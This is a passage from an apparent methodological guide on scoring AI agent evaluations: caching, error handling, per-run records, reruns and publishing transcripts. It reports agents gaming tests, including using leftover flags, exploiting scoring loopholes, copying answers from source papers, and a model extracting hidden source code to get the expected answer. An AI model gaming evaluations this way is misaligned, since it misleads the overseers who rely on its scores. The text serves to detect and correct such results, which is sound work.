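Inspect doesn't score a run that ends in an error unless the evaluator sets it to. By default, one such run stops the whole job, but the evaluator can choose to allow some errors. The documentation's example is a CTF evaluation that allows errors in up to 10% of runs. With 40 runs, four could be missing from the total, and 18 successes would then give a score of 50% (18 out of 36) instead of 45% (18 out of 40).

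A log's overall status isn't enough to rule this out. UK AISI describes a way to close a crashed job whose last few runs keep hanging, in which Inspect records those runs as errors and can then mark the whole job as a success. This prevents endless retries, but the "success" status means only that the job has finished.

### Cached replies

A reply cache stores a model's responses so that the people running an evaluation don't pay for the same request twice. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect's optional cache returns a stored reply if the new request has the same model name and address, conversation so far, settings, available tools and repeat number as an earlier one. Replies expire after a week by default.

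Suppose an evaluator runs the library challenge on Monday, repairs a fault in the harness, and runs it again on Thursday with the cache on. The prompt hasn't changed, so the agent's first command comes from Monday's cached reply. If the site returns the same output as before, the second command does too, and the whole attack can repeat this way if the flag is fixed and the site always responds the same way. The log will then show a success on Thursday even though the model generated nothing that day. A per-run flag breaks the repetition because it changes the page that displays it, so the harness has to request a new reply from the model.

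The conditions for reusing a cached reply include the number of the repeat, so five runs of one challenge get five separate sets of replies. If an evaluator turns this off, one lucky attack might count five times. A model name such as `gpt-5.5` may refer to a newer version after an update, while the cache still returns the old version's replies, so UK AISI recommends using a name that includes the version's date.

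Other tools have different caching rules. *Response Cache*, in the documentation for the evaluation tool lmms-eval, describes a cache that also treats a request as new if someone has edited the task's definition. LatticeFlow's *Caching* describes a commercial platform that by default reuses the results of whole tasks from earlier evaluations. This is convenient during development, but for a published score it is simpler to turn off every cache of replies or results and record that setting.

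### A record for every run

The remedy for all of these errors is a record that ties each verdict to one run.

| What the record contains | An error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A unique run identifier | A result from another batch, or two results for one run |
| The agent's settings and the model's dated version | Replies from an older model |
| Hashes of the sandbox and target images | A challenge that changed before the job resumed |
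| The harness and grader versions | Verdicts from different grading rules |
| The times of the reset, start and end | A result that is older than the reset |
| A hash of the transcript | A transcript that someone replaced or edited later |
| The submitted flag or file | A success without a correct submission |
| The grader's full output | A crash recorded as a failure |
| Cache settings, retries and earlier errors | A reused reply or an undisclosed second attempt |

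Inspect's logs already contain much of this, and a command exports a job's configuration so that someone can rerun the job. The documentation doesn't list image hashes among the exported items, so a CTF evaluator may have to record them separately.

A script can then compute the score again from the records:

1. Before the first run, the evaluator lists the identifiers of all planned runs and the versions they should use.
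2. After the last run, the script looks for one record per identifier. It rejects any record that isn't on the list, and stops if two records share an identifier. If a record is missing, the run is void.
3. It rejects a record if the versions differ from the list, the times fall outside the batch, the transcript doesn't match its hash, or the grader's output has a different run identifier.
4. It recomputes the per-run flag, compares it with the submitted string, and checks that this gives the recorded verdict.
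5. It adds up the verdicts and compares the total with the number in the draft report.

Without the list in the first step, a missing run can go unnoticed. Inspect, for example, has had faults where interrupting a job after grading could remove a finished run from the log, and where a damaged log could look like an empty one. File dates can't replace identifiers, because copying an old result can give the copy today's date.

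Sometimes a person has to correct a run's score after reading the transcript. Inspect keeps the original score alongside the new one, records who made the change and why, and recalculates the total.

### Forty runs with five bad ones

Suppose an agent makes 40 runs and the harness marks 18 as solved. On review, three of the 18 turn out to depend on leftover state. Two other runs, which the harness recorded as failures, are void because the target never started. That leaves 15 sound successes and 20 sound failures. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the other five runs.

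| Treatment of the five runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the original verdicts | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Count all five as failures | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Exclude all five | 15 of 35 | 42.9% |
| Rerun all five | 15 to 20 of 40 | 37.5% to 50% |

The first two scores differ by 7.5 percentage points, about one standard error for 40 runs. A larger evaluation would have a smaller standard error, but the difference between the treatments would remain if the same share of runs went wrong.

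Nobody has observed the agent fail these five challenges in a working, clean environment, so counting them all as failures is unsupported, even if it looks cautious. In two of the runs the agent had no target to attack, and in the other three it might have solved the challenge without the leftover flag.

Excluding the five runs takes little effort and gives a fair estimate if they are typical of the 40, but they may well not be. An agent stuck on a hard challenge has more reason to search its sandbox, so it is more likely to find an old flag. Excluding such runs would leave an easier set of challenges and raise the score.

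The result of a clean run is also difficult to estimate. In the study by Li and colleagues, agents did much worse with inherited unfinished work than without it, even though half of the inherited DeepSWE states already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests. Leftover state can evidently do harm when one would expect it to help, so an evaluator can't simply subtract its effect.

Rerunning is the best treatment because it replaces the missing observations with real ones. The evaluator should first repair the cause, then start each run from the beginning with the same agent and budget. If the repair changes a challenge, the evaluator needs to repeat every run of that challenge, including the sound ones.

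The evaluator must also rerun all five, whatever their original verdicts. If the reruns succeed at the same rate as the 35 sound runs, rerunning all five gives an expected score of 42.9%. Rerunning only the three false successes gives 40.7%, because the two void runs still count as failures. Rerunning only the two void runs gives 47.1%, because the false successes still count as successes. An audit therefore tends to lower the score if it checks only successes and to raise it if it checks only failures.

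Rerunning could reward an agent for taking a shortcut, which is a good reason to treat an agent that broke a clear rule differently from one that found a flag in its own working folder. CAISI suggests that evaluators can find and discard the affected runs by hand when violations are rare. When violations are common, it suggests adding a judge to the scoring system that automatically marks them as failures. In its revised CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI tells agents that causing the required effect without using the specified vulnerability will count as a failure. If the prompt contains a rule like this, a violation should stay a failure. The five runs in the example resulted from the evaluator's mistakes, so the agent should get a proper attempt.

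The published result should include the success counts from before and after the reruns. If two of the five reruns succeed, the report could read: "The agent solved 17 of 40 runs (42.5%). The harness originally recorded 18 successes. We found that three of these relied on leftover state and that two other runs had no working target, so we repeated all five." Readers who would handle the five runs differently can then calculate their own score.

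### How much a shortcut can add

Rerunning a tainted success also makes it possible to calculate the Mislead gap, which is the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. In the example, the three tainted runs had an average score of 1. If one of the three reruns succeeds, their average falls to 0.33, so the gap is 0.67. The overall score covers 40 runs, so the two successes that depended on the shortcut had added 5 percentage points to it.

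Shao and colleagues report five gaps, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Case | What produced the higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | An empty submission received full marks | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, scoring procedure | The agent exploited a loophole in the scoring | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback | The agent used the evaluator's responses to infer hidden information | 0.835 |
| Causal-discovery test | The order of the variables revealed which ones caused which | 0.621 |
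| Frontier Science | The agent copied from the paper that contained the answer | 0.447 |

In the WildClawBench case, the agent had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The harness's check marked the submission invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score.

The average of the five gaps, about 75 points, shouldn't be used as an estimate of how much shortcuts add to benchmark scores, because the cases aren't a random sample. Shao and colleagues could calculate a gap only where they had a credible score without the shortcut. They built the causal-discovery case to test their audit, and took the two EdgeBench cases from that benchmark's developers. The size of each gap also doesn't show how many runs were affected. The Frontier Science figure is the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper, which averaged 0.850, and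 the remaining runs, which averaged 0.403. Those two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how persistently the agent worked.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and three scoring rules

How bad runs were treated mattered more than anything else for one of OpenAI's models. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

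| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limit, so the confidence interval is very wide, with an upper end of more than a year of continuous work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far above the range METR tested.

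The choice also affects how the model compares with its competitors. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. With either of the other estimates, it would appear far ahead. METR concluded that the model's abilities were probably not significantly beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, not on its own measurement.

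METR doesn't report a fourth estimate from closing the loopholes and repeating the tasks. Getting one would be much harder than repeating five CTF runs after a faulty reset, because a model that cheats this often might find other loopholes in the repaired tasks. By publishing all three estimates, METR at least lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

### Publishing transcripts without giving away the solutions

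Outsiders can check how an evaluator handled bad runs only if they can see the evidence. For example, AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published results, but its reviewers may have missed some, and readers can't check without the transcripts.

Public transcripts have already helped correct results. CAISI points to SWE-bench, whose public repository includes transcripts of leaderboard submissions. After someone discovered that agents could find fixes in the projects' Git history, others went back through the transcripts to see how this had affected the rankings. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had it. The benchmark's documentation hadn't made the preferred setting clear.

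A published transcript of a successful CTF run contains a solution to the challenge. Future models may train on it, and agents with web access may find it. Per-run flags make the published flag useless in later runs, but the attack it shows will still work. If the target is real software, the transcript may also help someone attack unpatched systems.

Evaluators should usually publish all transcripts for old challenges with public solutions, since another transcript adds little risk. For private challenges, CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. The evaluator, not the model's developer, should choose the subset, preferably at random and including failures and void runs. If even this would reveal too much, the evaluator can publish the configuration and explain how it reviewed the transcripts.

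Evaluators can also publish the run records with a hash of each hidden transcript, and let an independent reviewer read the transcripts in private. The hashes don't reveal the solutions, but they let the reviewer confirm that nobody changed a transcript after the score came out. The reviewer needs to be free to publish its findings. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
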